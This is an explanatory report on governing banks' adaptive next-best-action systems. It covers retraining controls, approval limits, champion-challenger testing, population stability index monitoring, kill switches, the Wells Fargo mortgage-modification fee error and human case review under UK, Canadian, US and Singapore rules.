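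An adaptive model changes without anyone releasing it. According to *Updating adaptive models*, a page in Pega's 2022 documentation, the software retrains a model whenever the number of new responses passes a set threshold. Staff can also retrain a model early by selecting it, clicking "Update" and confirming. The instructions include no approval step, though a bank could add its own. With a threshold of 5,000 responses, the model for a popular message might be retrained every few hours, and the model for a rare one every few months.

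Staff still control how the model learns. They set the threshold and can give recent responses more influence by training on only a subset. Pega Academy's *Advanced settings of an adaptive model* advises that only a highly experienced data scientist should change the defaults. Giving recent responses more influence could make a card-offer model follow a burst of Christmas borrowing within days, so the bank should review changes to these settings as it would review a retraining by staff.

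A new offer can change what customers see even if every existing model and weight stays the same, because it competes with all the other actions. Suppose a bank adds a personal loan with a propensity of 0.02 and a value of 450. Its priority is 9, so it displaces a hardship message with a priority of 8. A compliance officer who checks only the wording of the loan offer would not notice the displacement. NAB now uses generative AI to design the workflows for new actions and aims to grow its catalogue from hundreds of actions to thousands. It reports that using generative AI has cut the time needed to build, test and deploy actions from days to hours, with data scientists still overseeing the work.

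Changes to business weights and eligibility rules can alter results just as much, but may be recorded only as a line in a log. The PRA expects sound, clearly documented management controls even for deterministic methods that fall outside its definition of a model. British banks would also struggle to argue that a next-best-action system contains no models. The PRA says in *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to comments on the draft principles, that the definition deliberately covers systems that recommend additional products to consumers. A useful log entry for a change to a weight would give the old and new values, the reason, who made the change and which second person approved it. Temporary weights should expire automatically so that a Christmas promotion, for example, does not still affect the ranking in March.

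A vendor's update can change how every model learns without touching the bank's settings. Some institutions asked OSFI for a grace period to validate such updates after deployment, since they have limited control over the vendor's timetable. OSFI did not add one, although it allows an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses before validation is complete. The bank can replay the same customer contacts through the old and new versions and investigate every case where a customer would see something different. To have time for this, it needs a contract that guarantees notice and lets it postpone the update. Security fixes are a reasonable exception, because leaving a known weakness open for weeks may be more dangerous than a slightly altered ranking.

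### What SS1/23 expects of models that recalibrate

In SS1/23, the PRA expects banks to apply the same test to material model changes whether they happen suddenly or build up over time in dynamic models, which it defines as models "able to adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs". The bank should compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes.

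The bank could save a copy of the card-offer model in January, then score the same customers in June with both the copy and the current version. Suppose the January copy predicts that 2% of customers will respond and the June version predicts 3%. If 2.1% respond, the model's learning since January has made its predictions worse. Without the saved copy, the bank could see that the June version was wrong but not that five months of learning had caused the error.

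The draft of SS1/23 had a separate clause on models that recalibrate dynamically. Some firms objected that recalculating performance tests automatically would take too much computing power and might be impractical for models such as those used in algorithmic trading. The PRA merged the clause into the one on model changes but still addressed the main risk, that a series of immaterial recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Some banks still found the requirement burdensome. Karolos Korkas, who works on algorithmic trading models, said in *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI* that having to check systems that operate continuously "puts lots of pressure on us".

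The PRA does not define how much change is material, and OSFI also expects institutions to set their own criteria for self-learning models. This flexibility makes sense because a 10% shift in predicted clicks on travel articles matters less than the same shift in the output of a model that sets credit limits. But it also allows a bank to set no criteria, or to set them so high that no change ever counts as material.

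Some evidence suggests that banks have left the criteria vague. In October 2025, the PRA (2025) discussed AI models with 21 firms. The slides for those meetings, the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), report that firms often tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but broadly did not set quantitative limits in their policies. The PRA considered current checks too infrequent and said that monitoring every six months, for example, might not be enough. An adaptive model that updates daily would go through about 180 versions in that time. The slides suggest keeping a running total of changes that are individually too small to count as material.

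### Approving a range in advance

Since nobody can approve every version, a committee can approve a range of permitted behaviour and state what triggers a new review. Similarly, a bank might let a loan officer lend up to $50,000 without asking a manager. The committee at the invented bank described earlier might set these limits.

| What changes | Allowed without review | Trigger for a new review |
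|---|---|---|
| Business weight | Up to 10% per edit | A larger edit |
| Audience for an offer | Growth of up to 5% a month through rule changes | Faster growth |
| Predicted response rate | Movement of up to 10% between monthly checks | A larger movement |

The committee approves the system with the hardship message's business weight at 2, so the message ranks above the card offer. Over the next three weeks, the card team raises the card's weight by 10% for a promotion. The card model then learns from a busy shopping period, and its estimate rises by 10%. Finally, staff reduce the hardship message's weight by 10% because some customers complain about seeing it too often.

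| Stage | Card offer | Hardship message | The customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 0.020 × 300 = 6 | 0.10 × 40 × 2 = 8 | Hardship message |
| Card's weight rises to 1.1 | 0.020 × 300 × 1.1 = 6.6 | 8 | Hardship message |
| Card model's estimate rises to 0.022 | 0.022 × 300 × 1.1 = 7.26 | 8 | Hardship message |
| Hardship message's weight falls to 1.8 | 7.26 | 0.10 × 40 × 1.8 = 7.2 | Card offer |

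Each change is within its limit, and no two of them would reverse the ranking. With all three, a customer sees a credit card instead of the offer of help the committee intended. Nobody approved that result, and the person who made the last edit may not have known about the other two.

Small changes also accumulate. If staff relax an eligibility rule each month so that the audience grows by 5%, an offer approved for one million customers reaches almost 1.8 million after a year. The original rule excluded the 800,000 extra customers, perhaps because they were often overdrawn.

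The bank can prevent the slow expansion by measuring every change from the approved version instead of from last month's. A cap of 15% above the approved audience would send the offer back to the committee in the third month. Measuring this way would not have prevented the reversed ranking, because each of those settings was still within 10% of its approved value. To catch that, the bank needs a limit on what the whole system does. Before every edit and after every model update, it could run the system on 1,000 customers whose salary recently stopped, and block any change that would show a card offer to more than 100 of them. At 300 milliseconds per decision, this test would take about five minutes.

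When an adaptive model crosses a limit, there is no edit to block, so the software has to stop the model from learning or return it to an earlier approved copy. Only the committee should be able to widen the limits, and each review should compare the system with the original approval as well as the most recent one. Otherwise the committee might approve a 15% increase in accepted customers every few months and end up allowing the same expansion.

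Tight limits add to reviewers' workload. If 2% of NAB's 3,500 adaptive models crossed a limit each week, reviewers would have 70 cases a week and would soon be approving them without much thought. The bank would use their time better by setting wide limits for travel insurance banners and narrow ones for credit offers.

### Champion–challenger tests and staged release

Banks run champion–challenger tests to find out how customers react to a new version. The current version (the champion) serves most customers, and the new one (the challenger) serves a small, randomly chosen share. Because the choice is random, the two groups differ only by chance, and the bank can attribute any difference in results larger than chance would explain to the new version.

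For example, a bank with five million app users might test the challenger on 1% of them, or 50,000 people. If 2% of customers respond to the champion's offers, a group of that size would usually produce between about 940 and 1,060 responses, allowing for chance. If the challenger gets 1,100, it is almost certainly better at getting responses.

The same test is much worse at detecting harm. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 take a credit card, and 5% of new cardholders normally fall behind on payments within a year. The bank would expect 50 of the 1,000 to fall behind, give or take about 14 by chance. If the challenger raised the number to 60, the bank would wait a year for the result and still could not distinguish the increase from chance.

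A larger test would give the bank better evidence but put more customers at risk. With 10% of users in the challenger group, the same increase would be from 500 customers in arrears to 600. That is far outside the normal range, but it would mean 100 additional people in arrears instead of ten. Commonwealth Bank has moved towards smaller tests, from a standard 10% of customers to sometimes needing 1% or less in digital channels, McMullan said, as reported by iTnews. Groups that small are probably enough to compare response rates, but a bank that relies on them for evidence of financial harm will miss much of it.

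Small groups also contain few people in unusual circumstances. If one customer in 500 has recently lost an income, the challenger group includes only about 100 such customers. A replay works better here because testers can select 1,000 of them.

An adaptive challenger model that keeps learning during a four-week test is a different model by the end. The bank can pause the learning during the test and get a clear result about one version. If it lets the model keep learning, the test compares two ways of learning, and the winner will change again once it serves all customers.

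A staged release increases the share of customers in steps, such as 1%, 10%, 50% and then all, with a check at each step. This helps the bank find problems that depend on volume. If a new message prompts one customer in 100 to ring the bank, the first stage produces 500 calls and the full release produces 50,000. The call centre may cope easily with 500 calls but be overwhelmed by 50,000. The bank should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before the release starts, because a team that sees good sales at 10% will be tempted to explain away a rise in complaints.

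Customers in these tests have normally not agreed to take part, and neither SS1/23 nor Guideline E-23 contains specific protections for them. In Britain, the Consumer Duty presumably covers them like other retail customers. A bank can apply the same eligibility rules to both versions, exclude anyone with a hardship flag from tests of credit offers, and set a number of complaints or missed payments at which the test stops. It also has to consider customers who do not get a new hardship message during a test. If early results show that the message helps people defer repayments, the bank should end the test and send the message to everyone eligible.

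A bank can compare a new model with the old one without applying the new model's decisions to customers. It can run the two side by side for a month, for example, and see where they disagree before deciding which customers, if any, to include in a live test. The new model is then a "challenger model", the PRA's term for any alternative whose output developers compare with the main model's.

### Speed against a stable version

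Releasing changes quickly benefits customers. If Commonwealth Bank's bushfire messages had taken eight weeks to launch, they would have been useless to many of the people who needed them. Fast release also lets a bank correct a bad rule the same afternoon. Slow approval can make changes riskier, because teams tend to save up edits and release them together, which makes it hard for testers to tell which one caused a fault.

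The commercial evidence is weaker. NAB claims a consistent rise of about 40% in customer engagement when its system guides the action. This figure is self-reported and measures engagement rather than whether customers were better off. It also does not separate the effect of frequent updates from that of personalisation. A bank that wants to justify continuous learning could compare it with monthly retraining on a random share of customers.

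Some firms at the Bank of England's roundtables preferred to control what whole systems produce. Their view is persuasive here, because the reversed ranking in the example is visible only in the outcome. But limits on outcomes cover only the harms that someone has thought to measure. A validator who studies a fixed version can find a fault that nobody was looking for, such as an input that records how often a customer visits a pawnbroker.

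Without a stable version, the bank may also be unable to explain its past decisions. If a customer complains in October about a loan offer from March, staff need the March model, weights and rules to find out why the offer appeared. The bank can keep this evidence by saving each version with a date and recording which version produced each decision. Guideline E-23 requires the inventory to include a model's version, its approver and the date it went live, but a single entry is not detailed enough for a model that changes every night.

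The pressure for speed is likely to grow. *The Science Behind Next-Best Action*, a Boston Consulting Group article (Palumbo, Lim and Siddiqi, 2026), describes a move towards systems in which learning loops "compound without human intervention" and models explore paths that people never specified. A committee could still limit the outcomes of such a system, but listing the permitted actions in advance would be much harder.

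For credit offers, a bank could turn off automatic updates and have staff retrain the models once a month. Suppose this lowers the response rate from 2% to 1.9% on a million offers a month. The bank would lose 1,000 acceptances a month, but its reviewers would have 12 versions a year to examine instead of 365. The committee can estimate the value of the lost sales and decide whether to accept that loss.

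## Monitoring live decisions and stopping them

Limits on a live system protect customers only if someone monitors the system and has the power to stop it. Staff choose a measure and set a threshold for it, and software alerts a named owner when the measure crosses that threshold. The owner investigates, then corrects the fault or stops the system, and the bank compensates any customers harmed.

In the earlier example of the lost hardship flags, the bank has five million app users and a rule that blocks credit offers to 40,000 of them. Suppose that at six each morning software counts the flags reaching the next-best-action system, and sends an alert if the count has fallen more than 5% in a day. After the hardship team's overnight move to a new database, the count is zero. The alert goes to the owner of the hardship rule and, if nobody answers within 30 minutes, to a duty manager. The owner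 can't tell which customers need protection, so she suspends credit offers to everyone while an engineer reloads the previous day's flags. Staff later find from the logs that 2,000 flagged customers saw a card offer before the suspension and that 30 of them took the card. They ring those 30, offer to close the accounts and refund any interest.

Each step can fail separately. A bank that tracked only the monthly response rate might not notice the lost flags. An alert sent to a shared mailbox on a Friday evening may wait until Monday. If the bank reloads the flags and closes the incident without doing anything more, 30 people will still have debts that the bank had meant to protect them from.

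### What to measure

Banks can measure a decision system at four points, and a fault that is obvious at one may be invisible at another.

| What the bank measures | Example for card offers | When the result arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of hardship flags; share of customers with no salary recorded | Same day | Customers with the same data who now behave differently |
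| Model accuracy | Predicted and actual responses in each score band | Days or weeks | Accurate selection of people who will struggle to repay |
| Actions customers receive | Share of people with a recent loss of income who see a card offer | Same day | Whether the action helped or harmed them |
| What happens to customers afterwards | Missed payments, complaints, months spent overdrawn | Months or years | What would have happened without the offer |

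For a next-best-action system, the count in the third row probably gives the most benefit for the effort. It takes little extra work because the bank already logs every message it displays, and it covers the rules, weights and models together.

SR 26-2 covers models in more detail than actions. The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies describe ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. They also describe outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with real-world results "relative to model objectives and business use". If the card-offer model's objective is to predict taps on a banner, a bank can satisfy this description by counting taps. The agencies let each bank set the performance thresholds and decide how often to run the checks.

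### The population stability index

Banks often check for drift in inputs and scores with the population stability index (PSI). It compares how customers are spread across bands now with how they were spread at an earlier date, usually when the developers built the model. The formula is

PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that at approval the bank divided customers into four equal bands by the number of days they spent overdrawn in the past month. A year later, the same band limits give different shares.

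| Band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest days overdrawn | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second band | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third band | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Most days overdrawn | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The products add up to about 0.23. Every product is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

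Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.10 as little change, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a major shift. The example falls just below 0.25. These thresholds are rules of thumb from credit scoring that spread in the 1990s through textbooks such as Edward Lewis's *An Introduction to Credit Scoring*. No theory links a PSI of 0.25 to a particular loss of accuracy or to harm to customers.

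The marks also ignore the number of customers. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly

(number of bands − 1) × (1 ÷ customers in the first sample + 1 ÷ customers in the second)

With ten bands and 150 customers in each sample, the PSI expected from chance alone is 0.12, which is above the lower threshold. With millions of customers in each sample, it is almost zero, so a PSI of 0.01 is a real change, though it may be unimportant.

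The PSI does not show which way the shares have moved. If the actual shares in the example were 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%, the PSI would still be 0.23, but the bank would have far more customers in constant overdraft instead of far fewer. The PSI also misses any change in how customers behave. When mortgage rates rise, people with the same income and the same days overdrawn may start missing card payments, and a PSI on those two inputs would stay at zero.

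PSI can also miss changes in small groups. The 40,000 customers with hardship flags are 0.8% of the bank's users. If half the flags disappeared, the PSI for that field would be about 0.003. If all of them disappeared, the formula would fail because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Analysts usually substitute a tiny share for zero, and with 0.01% the PSI comes to about 0.035. A dashboard with the usual thresholds would therefore show green even if all 40,000 customers lost their protection, whereas the simple count in the first example would catch the loss.

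### Results that come late or never

Accuracy is harder to monitor than inputs because the bank has to wait for the result. If a bank opens 5,000 card accounts a month and wants to know how many holders fall behind within a year, it will have opened 60,000 accounts before it gets its first full answer. It can watch for earlier signs, such as a missed first payment or cash withdrawals on the card, but it should first check that these signs predicted later arrears among past customers.

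A bank can observe repayment only by the people it lent to. If its credit model wrongly rejects people who would have repaid, the mistake does not appear in the bank's own records, and the default rate among its borrowers may look excellent. Credit reference data help a little, because some rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, though on different terms. Statisticians can also estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved from accepted applicants who resemble them. The bank most needs this estimate for the kinds of people it always turns down, but the estimate is weakest for them because there may be hardly any similar accepted customers.

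Personalisation has the same problem with offers that customers never see. Suppose an adaptive model starts with an estimate that 1% of customers will respond to the hardship message, when the true figure is 10%. With a value of 40, the message has a priority of 0.4, against 6 for the card offer, so it never wins arbitration. Because no customers see the message, the model gets no responses it could use to correct its estimate. A chart of predicted against actual responses would have no points for this message, and a hurried reviewer could easily mistake that for a clean result.

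### Random holdout groups

A bank can fill some of these gaps by letting chance, instead of the model, decide what a small group of customers sees.

To correct the estimate for the hardship message, the bank could pick at random from the permitted actions on one app visit in every thousand. With two million visits a day and ten permitted actions, each action would appear about 200 times a day. After a week, the hardship message would have been shown 1,400 times and drawn about 140 responses, more than enough to show that 1% was far too low. The eligibility rules would still apply, so nobody with a hardship flag would see a card offer. If the best action is worth $6 a display and a random one $2, the week would cost the bank about $56,000 in expected earnings.

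A different design measures the system's effect on people over time. The bank withholds all credit offers from a random 1% of its users, or 50,000 people, for a year. Suppose that 4.0% of them fall behind on a payment, compared with 4.3% of everyone else. Chance would normally move the first figure by no more than about 0.17 percentage points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Across the other 4.95 million users, that gap amounts to nearly 15,000 extra people in arrears.

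If credit offers earn the bank $5 per user a year, withholding them from 50,000 users for a year costs $250,000, which is modest for a bank with $8 billion of card lending. Some of those users will also miss a loan they would have wanted, although they can still apply for one themselves. Withholding hardship messages for a year would be much harder to defend. For these, the bank can compare two wordings or two sending dates, so that everyone still gets a message.

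Holdouts are most controversial in lending. To learn whether it rejects too many people, a bank could approve 1,000 randomly chosen applicants who scored just below its cut-off. If 15% of them default and each default costs $1,500, the bank loses $225,000 and 150 people end up with damaged credit records. The bank should therefore include only applicants who pass a separate check that they can afford the loan, which many countries already require by law.

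### Monitoring under the UK Consumer Duty

In Britain, the FCA's Consumer Duty legally requires firms to monitor regularly the outcomes their retail customers get, and to check whether any group of customers does worse than the rest. The board must review the results at least once a year. If a firm finds that its acts or omissions caused customers foreseeable harm, it must put this right, with compensation if appropriate.

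The Duty covers four kinds of outcome, and a next-best-action system affects all of them. For products and services, a bank could count the card offers it shows to people who have been overdrawn for most of the past three months. For price and value, it could work out how many customers with card debt would have paid less on a loan that the system never showed them. It can test understanding by asking new cardholders when their introductory rate ends. It can measure support by how long customers wait for help after tapping the hardship message.

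Ordinary marketing dashboards show none of these figures, which is a good reason for the second line to choose some of the measures.

Complaints are easy to collect, but they badly undercount faults in personalisation because customers can't complain about a message they never saw. Even visible faults may produce few complaints. If one affected customer in 1,000 complains, ten complaints imply about 10,000 affected customers. Staff therefore need to investigate the causes of complaints as well as count them. Each complaint record should link to the logged decision, because staff can't trace a complaint filed under "app, general" to the weight or rule behind it.

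Comparing vulnerable customers with others is difficult because banks know about so few of them. The FCA regards people as vulnerable when circumstances such as poor health, bereavement, low savings or difficulty with numbers make them especially susceptible to harm. In its Financial Lives surveys of 2022 and 2024, just under half of UK adults had at least one such characteristic. At the invented bank, 0.8% of users have a hardship flag. Hardship is narrower than vulnerability, but a report that compares flagged with unflagged customers still puts most vulnerable people in the unflagged group. The bank could add signs from its transaction data, such as returned direct debits, if it withheld them from the card team.

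The FCA's findings suggest that firms have found this work hard. In June 2024 it reported on outcome monitoring at 20 larger insurers and criticised many of them for tracking whether staff had completed a process instead of whether the customer had got a good result. Its March 2025 review of how firms in several parts of finance treat vulnerable customers also found weaknesses in the monitoring of those customers' outcomes. Neither review tested next-best-action systems, and the first concerned insurers, so they are only indirect evidence about banks' personalisation. But banks probably do no better with this software, because its effects are harder to see than those of an insurance claim.

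### What banks in Singapore did in 2024

More direct evidence of how banks monitor AI comes from Singapore. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and published its observations that December. MAS was looking for good practices to share with the industry, so its account probably describes better monitoring than the average bank has. The account is also now two years old.

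All the banks paid close attention to monitoring. They mostly tracked what they had tested before launch, including robustness, stability, data quality and fairness, against thresholds set during development and validation. Some used more than one threshold, such as an early warning before the main alarm, or one level for retraining the model and another for rebuilding it. Most had a process for tracking each breach from discovery to resolution and referring more serious ones to more senior people. A model that needed major redevelopment went back for validation and approval before the bank used it again.

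Tiers are useful because frequent checks on many models produce a lot of false alarms. A bank that checks ten measures a day on each of 1,000 models makes 10,000 daily checks. If 1% of them raise a false alarm, staff get 100 a day, and investigating each for two hours would take 25 people. Staff will soon stop investigating alarms properly. They can keep early warnings sensitive if those warnings go on a list for a weekly meeting and only alerts at the second threshold interrupt their work.

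The banks had stricter requirements for models that update themselves, such as extra checks for drift and tighter thresholds for notifying staff. They also revalidated AI more often and more intensively if, for example, it was critical to customer outcomes. However, MAS's list of common measures doesn't include what happened to customers afterwards. Measures carried over from validation are unlikely to include this, because no customer has used the system at that point.

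The banks generally had contingency plans, particularly for AI that supported high-risk or critical functions. They regularly reviewed and tested these plans, which set out alternatives to the AI, such as another system or manual work. According to MAS, only "a few banks" might also have kill switches for mission-critical uses such as trading. These switches deactivate AI that exceeds the bank's risk tolerance.

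### What happens when the bank stops the system

Kill switches came first in trading, probably because a fault there can cost millions of dollars in minutes and the bank itself bears the loss. A bad ranking of offers costs the bank little and may even earn it money, so banks are under less pressure to build a switch for it.

Turning off a whole next-best-action system can also harm customers, because it stops fraud alerts, bushfire warnings and hardship messages along with card offers. A better control has three settings. The first removes one action, such as the card offer. The second restores an earlier approved copy of a model or set of weights. The third replaces the ranking with a short fixed list, perhaps urgent alerts first, then help with repayments, then service reminders, with no credit offers. Somebody has to write that list, and the committee has to approve it, before it's needed.

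The person on duty should be able to use any of these settings without asking permission, because a mistaken stop loses a few hours of sales, while a delay may leave customers in debt for years. Restarting should require a second person from outside the business that earns the money.

Staff also need to rehearse stopping the system. A switch that works in the app may not stop 200,000 text messages already queued, or the suggestions that branch employees printed that morning. If a quarterly rehearsal takes 40 minutes to clear every channel, the bank can estimate how many more customers a real fault would reach after someone decides to stop it.

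### The Wells Fargo mortgage error

Alerts and switches are of little use if whoever receives the alert concludes that nothing is wrong. Wells Fargo learned in late 2013 that its software was overstating a fee when deciding which struggling homeowners could get easier mortgage terms. The bank did not fully correct the error until April 2018, and by then it had foreclosed on more than a thousand of the homeowners it had wrongly turned down.

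The decisions concerned loan modifications, which change the terms of a mortgage so the borrower can keep up with the payments. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022) describes the main federal scheme, the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP). It began in 2009 and paid the companies that administered mortgages $1,000 for each permanent modification, but required them to follow the Treasury's rules. Wells Fargo checked who qualified with a software tool, which included the lawyers' fees for foreclosing on the home in its calculation.

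The tool overstated those fees. According to the borrowers who sued, it was supposed to cap the fees at the HAMP maximum, but instead added that maximum to the fees the bank had incurred. If the lawyers had charged $1,800 and the maximum was $2,500, the tool would have used $4,300. For a borrower close to the cutoff, that could change an approval to a denial. The bank didn't charge anyone the inflated amount, according to its November 2018 securities filing, so borrowers could not have spotted the error on a bill. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* (2018), a page by lawyers for the borrowers, reproduces the relevant passage of the filing.

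The number of people affected grew for four years after the bank first disclosed the error.

| Date | Customers wrongly denied help | Foreclosures among them |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018, bank's filing | About 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018, bank's filing | About 870 | About 545 |
| October 2020, first court settlement | Not given | 505 |
| Late 2020, after a further search by the bank | Not given | 741 more, making 1,246 |
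| December 2022, regulator's order | About 3,200 accounts | Included, but not counted separately |

The first row comes from Fortune (2018), which also reported that the bank had set aside $8 million for compensation. The last row comes from a CFPB consent order, under which the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then the bank was paying about $77.2 million for this error, nearly ten times its first estimate. All 1,246 households had qualified for a loan modification, though not all of them would have kept their homes, since some borrowers default again after a modification.

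The reported dates of the error also changed. The bank first said the error ran from April 2010 to October 2015. A spokesman told Dodd Frank Update that the bank had corrected it on 20 October 2015, but the November 2018 filing gives the date as 2 October. The filing also reported related errors in the maximum allowable fees, which lasted from March 2010 until the bank introduced new controls on 30 April 2018.

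According to the CFPB, the bank became aware of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it, and concluded that it did not reduce borrowers' ability to get modifications. The bank tried to correct the calculation, presumably in October 2015, and found in March 2018 that the correction had failed. The order doesn't name the managers who made these judgements or explain how they reached them. The borrowers went further in their *Wells Fargo Mortgage Modification Lawsuit Amended Complaint*, alleging that the bank had failed to test the tool adequately for at least eight years and had concealed one of the errors from regulators. The case settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

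There is no public evidence that an automatic alert went off, and one based on drift probably would not have. The error was present from the spring of 2010, so almost any baseline would have contained it, and the PSI would have compared one set of wrong results with another. A count of refusals would not have looked odd either, because the some 3,200 bad outcomes were spread over eight years. Someone had to check the calculation itself to find the error, which happened in 2013.

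The cycle then broke down at the investigation. The bank could have found out whether the error harmed customers by rerunning every refused application with the correct fees and counting how many decisions changed. Even one changed decision would have disproved the 2013 conclusion. The same rerun after the 2015 correction would have shown whether the correction had worked. Both checks needed only records that a mortgage company would normally keep.

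According to the court order, the OCC had also found in May 2016 that a different mistake in one of the bank's loan decision tools had caused errors in 76,720 escrow accounts (which hold money for taxes and insurance) and about 184 incorrect refusals of modifications. The bank paid a $70 million penalty. A careful bank would have taken this as a warning and checked every other calculation in its modification software that summer, but nearly two more years passed before the bank discovered that the fee error was still there.

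The OCC's later findings are the best official explanation of why problems like this lasted so long. In September 2021 the OCC (2021) fined the bank $250 million over its handling of struggling mortgage borrowers and its breaches of a 2018 order. The accompanying OCC order does not mention the fee error. In it, the OCC found that the bank had failed to detect, prevent and quantify inaccurate modification decisions in good time because of inadequate controls, insufficient independent oversight and ineffective governance. Internal audit had not covered every aspect of decision problems that the bank already knew about. All three lines of defence had therefore failed on the same kind of decision. The bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings, as with the CFPB's order.

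Most of the remedies in the OCC's order are ordinary monitoring. The bank had to test its tools after each change, evaluate them every quarter, analyse complaints for root causes, and report to senior management how reliably the tools produced correct decisions. It also had to consider whether to pause foreclosures on affected borrowers until it had compensated them. For mortgages, such a pause matters more than being able to switch off the software, because a borrower can't easily get back a house that the bank has sold, even if the bank later corrects its decision.

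Alicia Hernandez, the first borrower named in the lawsuit, defaulted on the loan for her New Jersey condominium in about 2012 or 2013. Wells Fargo refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015, about two years after learning of the error. In 2018 it sent her a cheque for about $15,000 and a letter explaining that a miscalculation had caused the refusal. The borrowers' expert estimated that the first 505 households lost at most $50 million, or about $99,000 each, and they settled for $18.5 million before legal fees. The 740 in the second settlement received between $14,000 and $116,502 for economic losses.

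The CFPB's order against the bank ended in January 2025, according to Wells Fargo (2025). An American bank with a similar tool today could still decide that its fee calculation needs no model monitoring, because capping a fee is simple arithmetic, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

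## Human review of individual decisions

If a Wells Fargo employee had added up the lawyers' fees by hand for one refused mortgage modification, they would probably have noticed that the software's figure was too high. Reviewing individual cases can catch mistakes that don't show up on any monitoring chart, but only if the right cases reach the reviewer and the reviewer recognises what is wrong.

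### Four forms of case review

Banks can involve a person before a decision takes effect, while the system is running, after the decision, or when a customer asks. People in the industry often use "human in the loop" to mean that a person approves each decision beforehand, and "human on the loop" to mean that a person supervises the system and can intervene.

| Form of review | Credit refusal | Message chosen in milliseconds |
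|---|---|---|
| Approval before each decision | Practical for borderline or unusual applications | Impossible in the app; possible in a branch |
| Supervision with power to intervene | An officer can hold refusals before customers hear of them | A supervisor can watch totals and switch off an offer |
| Sampling afterwards | The bank can reopen a wrong refusal | Useful for finding faults, but the customer has already seen the message |
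| Review at the customer's request | Essential, and often a legal right | Rare, since customers don't know what they weren't shown |

Most credit applications can wait a few hours for an answer. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 card applications a day and its credit model refuses 600. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, checking every refusal takes 150 hours a day, which requires 20 people working seven and a half hours each. Reviewing only the 60 refusals closest to the cut-off requires two people. The bank could hold the other 540 for two hours while a credit officer scans the list for anything odd, such as an applicant with a high income and no debts.

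The reviewer's main advantage is that they can ask for more information. A self-employed plumber may get a low score because no salary arrives in his account each month. A reviewer can ask for two years of tax returns, work out his average income and approve a smaller limit. The reviewer should record the reason for this override so that the bank can later check whether similar overrides turned out well.

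Employees cannot review individual messages in the app before customers see them, because Commonwealth Bank's engine makes each decision in less than 300 milliseconds. For these messages, the bank has to rely on the eligibility rules, supervision of totals, and sampling. In a branch, the employee picks from several suggestions and so reviews each one before the customer hears it. The employee may also know that the customer has just mentioned being made redundant.

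### How many cases to sample

A random sample finds common errors easily and rare ones badly. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong and a reviewer checks *n* of them, chosen at random, then

P(at least one error in the sample) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 350 has about a 30% chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 3,500 has about a 97% chance. But the reviewer also has to recognise the error, and the table shows how much this affects the chance of catching one.

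| Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 350 cases | In 3,500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 97% |
| Half | 16% | 83% |
| One in ten | 3% | 30% |

A reviewer who recognises one error in ten needs 3,500 cases to get the same result as a perfect reviewer gets from 350. At ten minutes a case, the larger sample takes 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks. Training the reviewer may well be cheaper than enlarging the sample.

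A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 350 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.85%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a bank whose app shows two million messages a day, that rate would mean 17,000 wrong messages daily. If the reviewer finds a single error, the bank has to work out whether it was isolated or one of thousands, usually by searching the logs for similar cases.

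Reviewers can find errors with far fewer cases if they sample where errors are likely. Suppose a million decisions contain 1,000 errors, and 600 of these are among the 20,000 decisions about customers whose income recently stopped. The error rate in that group is 3%, so a random sample of 100 cases from it has about a 95% chance of including an error, nearly the same chance as a random sample of 3,500 cases from the whole million. The bank should still keep part of its sample random, because a targeted sample can only find errors where someone thought to look.

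Personalisation is also hard to review because nobody may have defined what counts as an error. If the formula ranked a card offer above a hardship message as its settings required, a reviewer who compares the result with the settings will mark it correct. A more useful question is whether a sensible branch employee who knew everything the bank knew would have mentioned the card to this customer. Two reviewers may answer differently, so the bank should give both some of the same cases and measure how often they agree.

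### Automation bias in lending and hiring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when there are good reasons to doubt it. A reviewer who has approved 400 correct refusals in a row may come to see checking as a waste of time. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A bank needs to guard against both, because they can lead reviewers to approve wrong decisions or overturn correct ones.

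The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest recent test on bank staff. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tests whether people who oversee an AI system prevent it from discriminating. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to return to the lender, which stood in for repaying a loan.

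The researchers then trained two kinds of model on the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy in the lending task from 92% to 85%, although the researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants.

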